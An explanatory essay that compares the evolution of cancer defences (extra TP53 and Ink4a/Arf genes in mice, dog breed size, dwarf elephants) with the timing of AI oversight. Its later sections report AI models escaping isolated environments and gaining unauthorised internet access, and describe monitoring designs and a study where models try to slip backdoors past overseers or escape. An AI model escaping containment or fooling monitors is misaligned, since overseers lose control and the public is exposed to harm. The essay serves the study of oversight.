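In 2002, García-Cao and colleagues bred mice with an extra copy of the entire TP53 gene, including the control regions that switch it on and off. These mice could make more p53 when their cells were under stress, without making it all the time. *Increased Arf/p53 activity in stem cells, aging and cancer*, a review by Carrasco-Garcia, Moreno and colleagues (2017), reports that the mice aged normally and developed fewer tumors than normal mice, both spontaneously and after exposure to cancer-causing chemicals. Sulak and colleagues add that mice with one or two of these extra copies were fertile.

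The Jackson Laboratory's *Strain Summary B6;CBA-Tg(Trp53)1Srn* lists tumor rates from the original experiments. Without any carcinogen, 17% of the mice developed lymphoma, and none developed tumors in the other organs listed. After exposure to carcinogens, 33% developed fibrosarcoma, a tumor of connective tissue, and 67% developed bladder cancer. The protection was therefore far from complete, but the summary gives no group sizes or rates for normal mice, so we can't tell how much the extra gene helped.

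Other researchers gave mice an extra copy of Ink4a/Arf, a stretch of DNA that codes for several tumor suppressors. One of them, Arf, blocks MDM2, the protein that marks p53 for destruction. *Increased gene dosage of Ink4a/Arf results in cancer resistance and normal aging* reports that these mice also resisted cancer and had a normal lifespan.

### Mice with overactive p53

Tyner, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2002) described a very different result in *p53 mutant mice that display early ageing-associated phenotypes*. A genetic experiment had accidentally deleted the first part of one of the mouse's two copies of the TP53 gene. The remaining part could code for a short piece of p53, which seemed to make the normal protein more active.

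Only two of the 35 mutant mice developed tumors, both small and confined to the lung, compared with more than 45% of the 56 normal mice. But the mutants lived a median of 96 weeks, compared with 118 for the normal mice. By 18 months, nearly all the mutants had lost weight and had hunched spines. They later developed thin bones and skin, and their wounds healed slowly.

Early death does not explain the mutants' low tumor rate, because more than half of the normal mice's tumors appeared while many mutants were still alive. The altered p53 may not have caused all the ageing, because the deletion extended past a neighbouring gene and Tyner and colleagues could not detect the short protein in the mice's tissues. However, a second strain with an altered TP53 gene showed some of the same signs of ageing. Mice of a third strain, which made another shortened p53, were unusually small and died early,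 and the males were sterile before they were a year old.

| Genetic change | Cancer | Ageing and reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| One or two extra TP53 genes with their own control regions | Less | Normal ageing, fertile |
| MDM2 reduced to about 30% of the normal level | Less | Normal ageing |
| One extra copy of Ink4a/Arf | Less | Normal ageing and lifespan |
| Two extra copies of Ink4a/Arf | Less | Longer life, but infertile males |
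| Shortened p53, Tyner and colleagues | 2 of 35 mice, compared with over 45% of normal mice | Early ageing, 19% shorter median lifespan |

Carrasco-Garcia and colleagues conclude that extra p53 is safe if the cell can still control it normally, but speeds up ageing if it is always active. The mice with less MDM2 complicate this distinction, since Sulak and colleagues describe p53 activity in these mice as constantly high. The level of p53 activity probably matters as well as whether the cell can control it.

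### What a spare defence costs a small animal

A single extra TP53 gene under normal control had no obvious disadvantage in the laboratory, but even a small disadvantage could matter in evolution. In the earlier worked example, a 0.2% drop in reproduction was enough to stop a duplicate from spreading among 1-kg animals. If litter sizes vary by about 30% around their average, detecting such a drop would take roughly 350,000 litters in each group. Laboratory mice also have plenty of food and few infections, so they may not suffer from a defence that would be a burden in the wild.

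Conversely, some of the harm in laboratory mice may matter little in nature. The mutants that Tyner and colleagues studied looked normal until they were 12 months old, and few wild mice live that long. But wild mice also have little time to develop cancer, so they would gain little from the protection.

Infertility is more serious because it affects young animals too. The nearly infertile male mice mentioned earlier had 15 extra TP53 genes with an artificial control region. Males with two of these genes had reduced fertility and abnormal sperm, while males with one were fertile. Sulak and colleagues suggest the harm begins above two or three extra copies. However, mice with two extra copies under normal control were fertile, so the harm does not depend only on the number of copies.

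Extra copies of Ink4a/Arf can also cause infertility. *The Senescence Markers p16INK4A, p14ARF/p19ARF, and p21 in Organ Development and Homeostasis* notes that mice that inherited an extra copy from each parent had less cancer and lived longer, but the males were infertile. A duplicate with this effect could spread at first, because nearly every carrier would inherit it from only one parent. As it became common, more males would inherit it from both parents and be unable to breed, so it would be unlikely to reach the whole population.

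Sulak and colleagues argue that extra copies of TP53 must have a disadvantage because working duplicates are so rare. They found a single TP53 retrogene in the tenrec that arose separately from the elephant's, but they know of working duplicates only in elephants and perhaps some bats. If extra copies didn't benefit small animals, that would explain the rarity equally well.

The harm done by an extra gene copy also depends on how the gene was duplicated. The mice that García-Cao and colleagues bred resemble animals in which a whole stretch of chromosome, including the control regions, has duplicated. A retrogene without those regions may be inactive, which does little harm but gives no protection, or nearby DNA may switch it on at the wrong times.

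A small animal can therefore probably carry one or two normally controlled spare genes without serious harm. But for defences to evolve before large bodies, a spare gene must also spread and keep working, which requires luck or some other benefit. One possible benefit is slower ageing. Carrasco-Garcia and colleagues describe mice with extra copies of both TP53 and Ink4a/Arf that lived longer than normal mice, even when the researchers excluded animals with cancer. Such genes might therefore spread in a small, long-lived species because they slow ageing, and later protect larger descendants from cancer.

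### Dogs bred for size

Dog breeds range from the 2-kg Chihuahua to the 77-kg mastiff. Nunney (2024), in *The effect of body size and inbreeding on cancer mortality in breeds*, compared the share of deaths due to cancer in 81 breeds from the United States, 68 from Britain and 119 from Finland. The results fitted a version of the multistage model in which most cancers need four driver mutations:

p = A × W × T^4

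where p is the share of a breed's deaths due to cancer, W is its weight in kilograms, and T is its expected lifespan in years. A is a constant, about 7.84 in 10 million for the 85 breeds in at least two of the data sets. Nunney estimated lifespan from weight, as T = 13.3 − 0.08 × W, so that a breed's own cancer rate would not affect the estimate. The two formulas give these predictions:

| Breed weight | Expected lifespan | Predicted share of deaths due to cancer |
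|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 12.9 years | 11% |
| 10 kg | 12.5 years | 19% |
| 20 kg | 11.7 years | 29% |
| 33 kg | 10.7 years | 33% |
| 60 kg | 8.5 years | 25% |

Real breeds roughly follow this curve. Cancer caused no more than 10% of deaths in Chihuahuas, Pomeranians and Pekinese. Of the nine breeds with the highest shares of deaths from cancer, six weighed between 29 and 42 kg, while the three breeds above 60 kg had lower shares. The largest breeds die younger, so they have less time to get cancer. A 60-kg dog has about six times as many cells as a 10-kg dog, but its shorter life cuts its predicted risk to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

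Inbreeding does not seem to explain the pattern. Nunney compared each breed's excess or shortfall in cancer with several measures of inbreeding and found no reliable link, though more inbred breeds tended to die younger than expected for their weight.

Genes from a breed's founders clearly matter in some cases. All ten terrier breeds with more than one cancer estimate had more cancer than the model predicted, by an average of 55%. But when Nunney averaged related breeds into 16 groups, the curve hardly changed, so no single family of breeds accounts for it. More than half of the variation between breeds remains unexplained.

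Faster ageing is harder to rule out. Large breeds seem to age faster than small ones, for unclear reasons, but in the model their short lives only mean less time to get cancer. If ageing faster also makes cells turn cancerous sooner, the model's estimate of the effect of cell number will wrongly include some of that cancer. And if cancer is one reason large breeds die young, adjusting for lifespan hides part of the harm it does to them.

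The way large dogs grow may contribute more to some of their cancers than the number of cells they have. In an earlier paper, Nunney cites a more than 150-fold increase in bone cancer in dogs over 35 kg. This increase is far larger than expected from cell number, and may result from the long period of bone growth in large breeds.

Most large dog breeds are no larger than their wild ancestors. Nunney assumes wolves weigh roughly half as much as humans, or about 30 kg. Comparing a 5-kg dog with a 30-kg dog therefore means comparing an animal much smaller than a wolf with one about the same size, and neither needs better cancer defences than a wolf has. Only the heaviest breeds are examples of growth without new defences.

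If the formula also holds at each age within a dog's life, a 60-kg dog has a 25% risk of dying of cancer by age 8.5, compared with 12% for a 30-kg dog. These figures are model predictions, but they are the best estimate from dogs of how much cancer risk rises when large bodies evolve before stronger cancer defences.

### Have any breeds caught up?

Nunney found no breed with reliably less cancer than the model predicted and concluded that selective breeding has not strengthened defences in large dogs. Breeders usually choose young dogs, so cancers later in life have little effect on which animals reproduce.

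New gene duplications would also take far too long. At the rate Nunney estimated for elephant TP53 retrogenes, a breed with 100 breeding animals would produce a new duplicate of a given gene about once every 4,500 generations. Most European breeds have existed for perhaps 50 to 100 generations. Selection could act faster on existing genetic differences. In Scottish deerhounds, for example, inherited differences account for about 69% of the variation in bone-cancer risk, so breeders could probably reduce the disease by selecting against it.

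Da Silva compared seven ancient breeds, which have little modern European ancestry, with 104 modern European breeds to see whether older breeds have evolved better cancer defences. At the same weight, ancient breeds lived 1.29 years longer and had smaller litters. At 50 kg, litters averaged about 6.9 puppies in ancient breeds and 7.9 in modern ones. Da Silva interprets the smaller litters as a trade-off for stronger cancer defences, though having fewer puppies might itself lengthen a dog's life.

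The evidence on cancer is much weaker. In modern breeds, the share of deaths due to cancer rose from 17% at 10 kg to 29% at 50 kg. In ancient breeds it appeared to fall with weight, but da Silva had cancer data for only three breeds, the basenji, the chow chow and the Tibetan mastiff. That trend depends heavily on the mastiff, the largest of the three, which had just 72 deaths in the Finnish records.

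da Silva also disputes Nunney's claim that cancer strikes too late for selection to act. In records from 82 breeds, cancer's share of deaths rose from 12% at the age of two to 39% at seven. da Silva then calculated how many puppies giant dogs would have between the ages of two and six if their survival and litter sizes matched those of large dogs. The total rose from 36.8 to 39.7, an advantage of about 8%. This is far above the 0.5% that selection would need to outweigh chance in a breed with 100 breeding animals.

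The calculation overstates the benefit of a cancer defence. It removes giant dogs' extra deaths from every cause, not only cancer, and about a third of the gain comes from the larger litters of older large dogs. It also assumes that dogs breed whenever they can, whereas breeders decide which dogs mate and how often.

That control also limits what we can learn from dogs about wild animals. A giant breed can survive high cancer rates because people feed it, treat its illnesses and keep breeding it. A wild lineage with the same problem might stop getting bigger or die out. Wild lineages also usually evolve larger bodies much more slowly, which gives defences more time to evolve. Dogs show that evolving a larger body without new defences brings more cancer, but not that the ancestors of elephants or whales ever went through such a stage.

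### Elephants that shrank

*Palaeoloxodon falconeri*, an extinct elephant from Sicily, stood about a metre tall. In *Palaeohistology reveals a slow pace of life for the dwarfed Sicilian elephant*, Köhler, Herridge and colleagues (2021) put its average weight at 252 kg, about 2% of the 11,500 kg they give for its mainland ancestor.

Earlier researchers had estimated from the elephant's weight that it lived for about 26 years. Köhler and colleagues studied growth lines in its bones, teeth and tusks, which record age much as tree rings do. They concluded that it matured at about 15 and could live for at least 68 years. The lifespan estimate comes from only six tusks, but it suggests that the elephant's body shrank without shortening its lifespan.

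The dwarf may therefore have needed much of its ancestor's protection, and keeping all its ancestor's TP53 copies would not necessarily have given it surplus defences. Under Peto's formula, the fall in mass alone would reduce its intrinsic cancer risk about 46-fold. If its lifespan had also dropped from 68 years to 26, the risk would have fallen by another factor of about 320, or nearly 15,000-fold in total.

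The mainland ancestor probably had many TP53 retrogenes. *Palaeogenomes of Eurasian straight-tusked elephants challenge the current view of elephant evolution* describes partial nuclear genomes from two straight-tusked elephants, which were close relatives of African forest elephants. African elephants, Asian elephants and mammoths all have many TP53 retrogenes, so straight-tusked elephants very likely inherited them too. *Ancient DNA from Palaeoloxodon naumanni in Japan reveals early evolution of Eurasian* cannot show whether an island relative in Japan lost any, because it analyses only mitochondrial DNA, which does not contain TP53.

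Even a complete dwarf genome might show little change, because island dwarfs evolved so recently. If a population stayed small for 300,000 years and its DNA changed at a typical mammal rate of about two letters per billion each year, a retrogene of 1,200 letters would collect fewer than one mutation on average. Intact copies would therefore not show that selection had preserved them. The loss of several working copies in that time, however, would suggest that selection had removed them.

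The evidence from living species that shrank is also inconclusive. African forest elephants kept their many TP53 retrogenes but are still very large, and the small mammals that switched telomerase back on may never have had large ancestors.

A better test would be a lineage that became small and short-lived millions of years ago, and in whose large relatives biologists have already found working extra copies of tumor-suppressor genes. If the small species still had working copies, that would show small animals can keep surplus defences for millions of years. If the copies had disappeared quickly, unneeded defences would probably be harmful, and the small ancestors of elephants would have had trouble keeping a spare copy until the lineage evolved larger bodies.

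## What the order of events in animals implies for scaling AI and overseeing it

AI developers also have to decide whether to build oversight (the testing, monitoring, restriction and human review meant to catch and stop harmful behaviour) before, while or after they make a system more capable. Cancer defences in large animals are only an analogy for this oversight. Neither biologists nor AI researchers seem to have applied the evolution of tumor suppressors to this decision, so any lesson from it is an untested inference.

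AI developers can use some of the distinctions biologists have had to draw between easily confused things, such as a defence that exists and a defence that works. But they can't learn from elephants what they ought to do, because evolution has no aims.

### How well the two cases match

In this comparison, a larger body corresponds to a more capable or more widely used AI system, cancer to harmful behaviour by the system, and tumor suppressors to oversight. The match is closest for amount of use, because a system that carries out more tasks has more chances to do something harmful, just as a body with more cells has more chances for one of them to turn cancerous. If each task has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one such failure is about 0.1% over a thousand tasks, and over ten million tasks a failure is almost certain.

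Greater capability is a poorer match for body size. An elephant has more cells than a mouse, but its cells are no better at escaping control. A more capable AI system may do more damage with each action and may also be better at getting past safeguards. Tumors do evolve ways around the body's defences, but these normally die with the animal, whereas developers usually carry an AI system's abilities over into the next one.

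Most cancers start in a single line of cells, but every copy of an AI model has the same internal settings, so a fault that arises in training is present in all of them. This is closer to Li-Fraumeni syndrome, in which every cell carries a faulty TP53 gene, than to ordinary cancer.

### Promises to put safeguards first

Several AI companies have promised to have safeguards ready before their models develop dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such policies share a commitment to stop developing a model if dangerous capabilities appear before the protections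 are ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for capability in dangerous fields. OpenAI commits not to release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

At the High threshold, safeguards must come before release but can come after training. Whether they count as "first" depends on which step they are compared with, as it did with the elephant's tumor suppressors. An AI system has at least three steps that matter: training, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public.

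Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies also let selected partners use some models before anyone else. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. This kind of restriction comes before wide use but after the capability exists, so it cannot prevent harm during training or inside the company.

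Some newer rules apply earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally each document would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration. Anthropic has a review process before internal use, described in its *Risk Report* (2026).

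A company can also change its promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary, has been at version 3.4 since 8 July. It now relies on a public roadmap of safety goals and on regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. GovAI's analysts accepted the change to version 3.0 on balance, because they thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. They added that the effect would depend on how Anthropic used its new freedom and how other companies reacted. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility.

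Revisions can also strengthen oversight. According to Anthropic's change notes, version 3.2 of its policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, the power to request external review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But a policy that leaves the company free to judge each case does not guarantee that safeguards will come before capability, so finding the actual order requires looking at what companies did.

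### Scaling and safeguards in step

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes an approach closer to developing safeguards and capability together. It sets out three kinds of safeguard: monitoring, alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and security measures that limit what the model can reach. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and says this will allow all three safeguards to scale with capability.

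Nunney objected to Peto's similar idea about animals on the grounds that protection gained as a by-product of growth need not match the added risk, and the same objection applies here. A more capable model may be both a better guard and a more dangerous system, but its ability to guard and its danger need not grow at the same rate, so developers have to measure both.

The new monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token, or piece of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a serious boundary violation looks likely, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within the next 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

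This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Because that amount rises with use, a company does not outgrow the burden and will always be tempted to monitor less. Like the duplicated tumor suppressor in the earlier worked example, monitoring may take more resources than it saves at first. A developer who expects a system to become much more dangerous has a reason to start monitoring before the benefit is visible.

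Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for safeguards it has not yet built, partly so that public deadlines will push departments to cooperate. The October version went beyond safeguards for individual models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that rules against releasing dangerous models may need to be combined with measures on the speed of research. Building safeguards alongside capability works only if capability does not get too far ahead.

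### Safeguards that followed failures

OpenAI's record in the second half of 2026 looks more like "size first", in short repeated steps. The trouble began in July with a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

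| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Isolated environments had not contained its models | Paused some uses of models in research, then began to require stronger isolation |
| 7 August | A coming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability | Required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| By 18 August | Its monitoring and containment needed further work | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold |
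| 1 September | Astra did meet the Critical threshold | Required stronger safeguards for release |
| 20 September | A research model had gained limited internet access through a configuration error | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" | Delayed its release |

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a Critical rating means that, with the right tools and access, a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Critical threshold was supposed to ensure that safeguards came before the capability. But OpenAI could apply the threshold only after it had recognised the capability, and by then the model existed. Its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the uses it thought most dangerous and did not cover every training run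 in which models used tools. Astra may therefore have had Critical ability for some time before all the matching safeguards were in place.

The September pause was also a response to a failure, but OpenAI's monitors had limited the damage by catching the model that had reached the internet. The company had extended its monitoring only weeks earlier, after the July incident, so its response to that failure may have helped contain the next one. AI capabilities and safeguards increased alternately, as body size and tumor suppressors may have done in animals.

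OpenAI noticed the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra at a different step, after training but before release, and delayed the model. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI wanted to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

When training resumed, OpenAI barred its frontier models from the internet during training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and release. EconoTimes describes them in more detail:

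- During research, teams of models try to break out of the isolated environments, and monitors track all activity by the most capable models.
- Before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.
- Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test the most capable models.

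OpenAI requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and the most capable research models also stop if that system becomes unavailable. OpenAI did not claim that its isolated environments were impossible to breach. On the day OpenAI published these measures, California's attorney general announced a lawsuit over at least 80 incidents in which the company's AI agents had escaped testing environments.

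OpenAI now has safeguards ready before its next step in capability, but it built many of them because of what went wrong at the last step. An observer who saw only November's list of safeguards could easily conclude that they had come first. Biologists have the same difficulty telling which came first when they find both a large body and extra tumor suppressors at the end of a long branch of the evolutionary tree.

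### Does oversight keep pace?

Company records show when safeguards appeared, but not whether they are strong enough. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play four games against each other, with one side acting as overseer and the other trying to defeat oversight.

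They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. The chance that the overseer wins is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

where G is the overseer's rating in that game and H is its opponent's. With equal ratings the chance is 50%. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins only one game in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers also took a general rating for each model from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between answers. For each game, they measured how much a higher general rating improved a model's performance as overseer and as opponent. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's.

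| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy through discussion and votes | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% | Overseer |

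A judge who picked a side at random in Debate would be right 50% of the time, so its much higher figure is less impressive than it looks. None of the four results is reassuring. Success also falls as the gap in ability widens, even in the games where overseers gain more from being capable, because the estimates are based on an overseer that stays weak while its opponent improves.

In Backdoor Code, more capable models did better at the attack mainly because their altered programs more often still ran correctly. Among programs that ran correctly, the more capable models were no better at hiding the change from the overseer, so the result is less alarming than it first appears.

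Engels and colleagues also studied whether it would help to use a chain of models, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overseers have a 400-point advantage in some game over opponents of equal general ability, and that both sides gain one point in the game for each point of general ability. Against an opponent 400 general points stronger, a single overseer would succeed 50% of the time. With one model in between, each step would succeed about 76% of the time, and both together about 58%. With three in between, the chance that all four steps succeed would fall to about 52%.

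Without the initial advantage, the chain lowers the chance of success from about 9% with a single step to about 6% with two smaller ones. Small steps in capability therefore help if the overseer starts each one with an advantage, but they are not safer in themselves. This is a reason to build that advantage before scaling.

The exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o, were far weaker than those of late 2026. They tried to defeat oversight because the researchers told them to, and the researchers simulated only single steps, not whole chains. The finding more likely to hold for newer systems is that the balance between overseer and opponent differs from task to task, so a company whose monitoring works well for one kind of misbehaviour cannot assume it works as well for another.

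*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) approaches the question mathematically, with a model in which AI systems do research and a share of their labour goes to oversight. In one example, oversight improves at the rate

θ × A ÷ S

where A is AI capability, S is the capability of oversight, and θ is the share of labour that goes to it. Dividing by S means that each improvement in oversight makes the next one harder.

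If θ is constant and capability grows exponentially, this equation implies that S eventually grows only with the square root of A, so a 100-fold rise in capability would bring a tenfold rise in oversight. Quadrupling the share of labour would eventually double S, but the ratio of oversight to capability would keep falling. If capability stood still, oversight would continue to improve, so under these assumptions a pause would reverse the long-run decline in the ratio, which a larger safety budget could not do.

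The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and with other values oversight could keep up. The paper also assumes, for the sake of the model, that the ratio of S to A measures adequacy, which has not been proven for AI. It suggests measuring how quickly oversight research gets harder and how much it gains from extra labour, as well as how much money it receives.

### Preparing first or learning from use

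The argument for building oversight first is strongest where a failure would be irreversible. Engels and colleagues note that developers may have only one chance to control the first AI systems that surpass humans. If so, a safeguard built after the first serious failure would have no value. OpenAI's incidents in July and September show that a failure can happen before release, since capable models can already reach outside systems during research.

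Early risk management may also be less of a burden, which is why *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing it before the final training run. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk from AI depends on what safeguards developers build, how they test them, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, a developer who scales first accepts a risk that better preparation could have lowered.

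However, some safeguards are hard to design before the system exists, and rules written far in advance may protect against the wrong dangers. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI may not become as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability adds complexity. Axios notes that most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, when many of its concerns were theoretical, and that the company was rewriting it in August 2026.

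Deploying systems also gives developers evidence they could not get otherwise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* uses experience with earlier models to argue that current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden faults. The report acknowledges that this argument is limited because capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues more broadly against drastic early restrictions. It recommends reducing uncertainty and building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from failures. It warns that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence will make things much worse, for example by adding to inequality. This argument depends on society being able to recover from failures, so it is much more convincing for biased or unreliable products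 than for a system that could permanently escape control.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the right time to add a safeguard depends on the safeguard. Nobody needed to observe Astra to know that cutting off the internet limits what a model can do. A company can install network barriers, a reliable way to halt a job and basic monitoring before a large training run, and it has little reason to wait. But researchers may need to see how a new model fails before they can design tests for particular kinds of misbehaviour, which is an argument for small trials under strict limits. OpenAI did something like this when it paused its largest run and used smaller ones to check its safeguards.

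### Where the analogy breaks down

Natural selection responds only to harm that has already happened, which is the main reason to expect that animals evolved large bodies before cancer defences. AI developers can build protection against harm that nobody has yet suffered, so evolution's slow response doesn't justify waiting.

If some lineages had extra tumor suppressors before they evolved large bodies, by chance or for another purpose, this shows only that a defence can come first. It doesn't show that AI developers can rely on luck to supply one, or on whatever safeguards happen to be available.

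AI failures can also harm others more widely than cancer does. A tumor nearly always stays within one animal, and a lineage can thrive despite losing some members to cancer. An AI system that breaks into a hospital's computers harms people who had no part in building it, and a large enough failure could affect everyone. Engels and colleagues calculate how repeated risks add up when any single failure is permanent. If each new round of oversight had a 1% chance of failing permanently, the chance of still being in control would fall to one half after about 69 rounds.

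Lineages whose defences failed could also die out while others survived, so looking only at living species probably leads us to underestimate the danger of growing without defences. There are only a few leading AI developers, and a failure at one could do harm far beyond that company. The survival of elephants is therefore a poor argument for scaling AI before building safeguards.

AI development also moves much faster than evolution, but this does not clearly make oversight easier or harder. A lineage may wait millions of years for a useful gene duplication, while OpenAI changed its monitoring within weeks. However, developers can also scale up AI far faster than animals can evolve larger bodies, so the outcome depends on whether oversight improves faster than AI scales.

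Competition may push both animals and companies to grow too soon. A company that expects customers to reward the most capable model has much the same incentive to grow as a male that must fight for mates. Unlike animals, AI companies can try to agree to stop growing, and according to Axios the leading ones have signed a joint letter on pacing frontier AI development. Beaumont reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other industry leaders have called for a slowdown because they lack adequate safeguards for the most capable systems. It is uncertain whether companies will keep to such an agreement.

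Numbers from biology do not transfer to AI. The mismatch between cell numbers and cancer that Simons stresses results from millions of years of selection on cells that follow the same basic rules in every mammal. It gives no estimate of how fast AI risk rises with capability or how much oversight would offset it.

### What still holds for AI

Some findings still apply to AI despite these differences, because they concern how defences work in general rather than how evolution works. One is that an animal can have a defence without being protected by it, since most of the elephant's TP53 retrogenes may do little or nothing. The 2026 paper *Measuring AI R&D Automation* makes a similar distinction for AI companies. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much a company achieves. A company may have the staff and tools for oversight but decide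 not to use them because of cost, or neglect to use them. The date of a safety policy, like the date of a gene duplication, is therefore only the earliest time protection could have begun.

The paper also notes that using AI to do AI research could narrow the gap or widen it. AI tools might help people understand and control the research, or the research might need more oversight than before. To find out which had happened, a company would have to test its safeguards rather than count them, for instance by checking how often its monitors catch deliberate violations.

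Also, extra defences help most when they fail independently. A retrogene that works only through normal TP53, for example, stops helping when TP53 fails. Suppose two monitors of an AI system each miss 10% of its dangerous actions. About 1% will get past both if their errors are unrelated, but the full 10% may if the monitors are copies of the same model with the same blind spot. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's plan to have models do most of the security work. Models from one company may share faults with the systems they monitor, so some safeguards, such as physical network barriers, should not depend on a model's judgement.

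The telomere limit suggests that a general limit can be a sensible first defence. It caps cell divisions whatever mutations the cells have, and large mammals may have inherited it from small ancestors. Restrictions on an AI's internet access, computing power or running time similarly limit harm without requiring anyone to predict its cause. Such limits are not sufficient, because human tumors get past the telomere limit, and OpenAI's research model got past a network restriction through a configuration error. A general limit makes it less dangerous to learn from failures, but developers still need monitoring to notice when the limit has failed.

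Low rates of harm are also weak evidence of good preparation. Elephants' low cancer rate today doesn't show whether their defences evolved before or after their large bodies, and a company without recent incidents may have strong safeguards, weak detection or good luck. Giant dog breeds die too young to show the full effect of their size on cancer, and a short test of an AI system may likewise end before a rare failure appears.

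For developers, the most practical lesson is about when to require a safeguard. If they require it only once tests show that a model is dangerous, it will arrive after the danger, as it may have done with Astra. They could instead require it at a lower level of capability, with a margin large enough to cover errors in testing and any jump during the next training run. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a capability becomes dangerous at a test score of 80, that the test can understate the true score by 10 points, and that one training run can add 15. The safeguard would then have to be working before any run that starts from a measured score of 55 or more. Unlike natural selection, developers can set such a margin, but only if they can estimate the size of the next jump, and for frontier models that estimate is still very uncertain.
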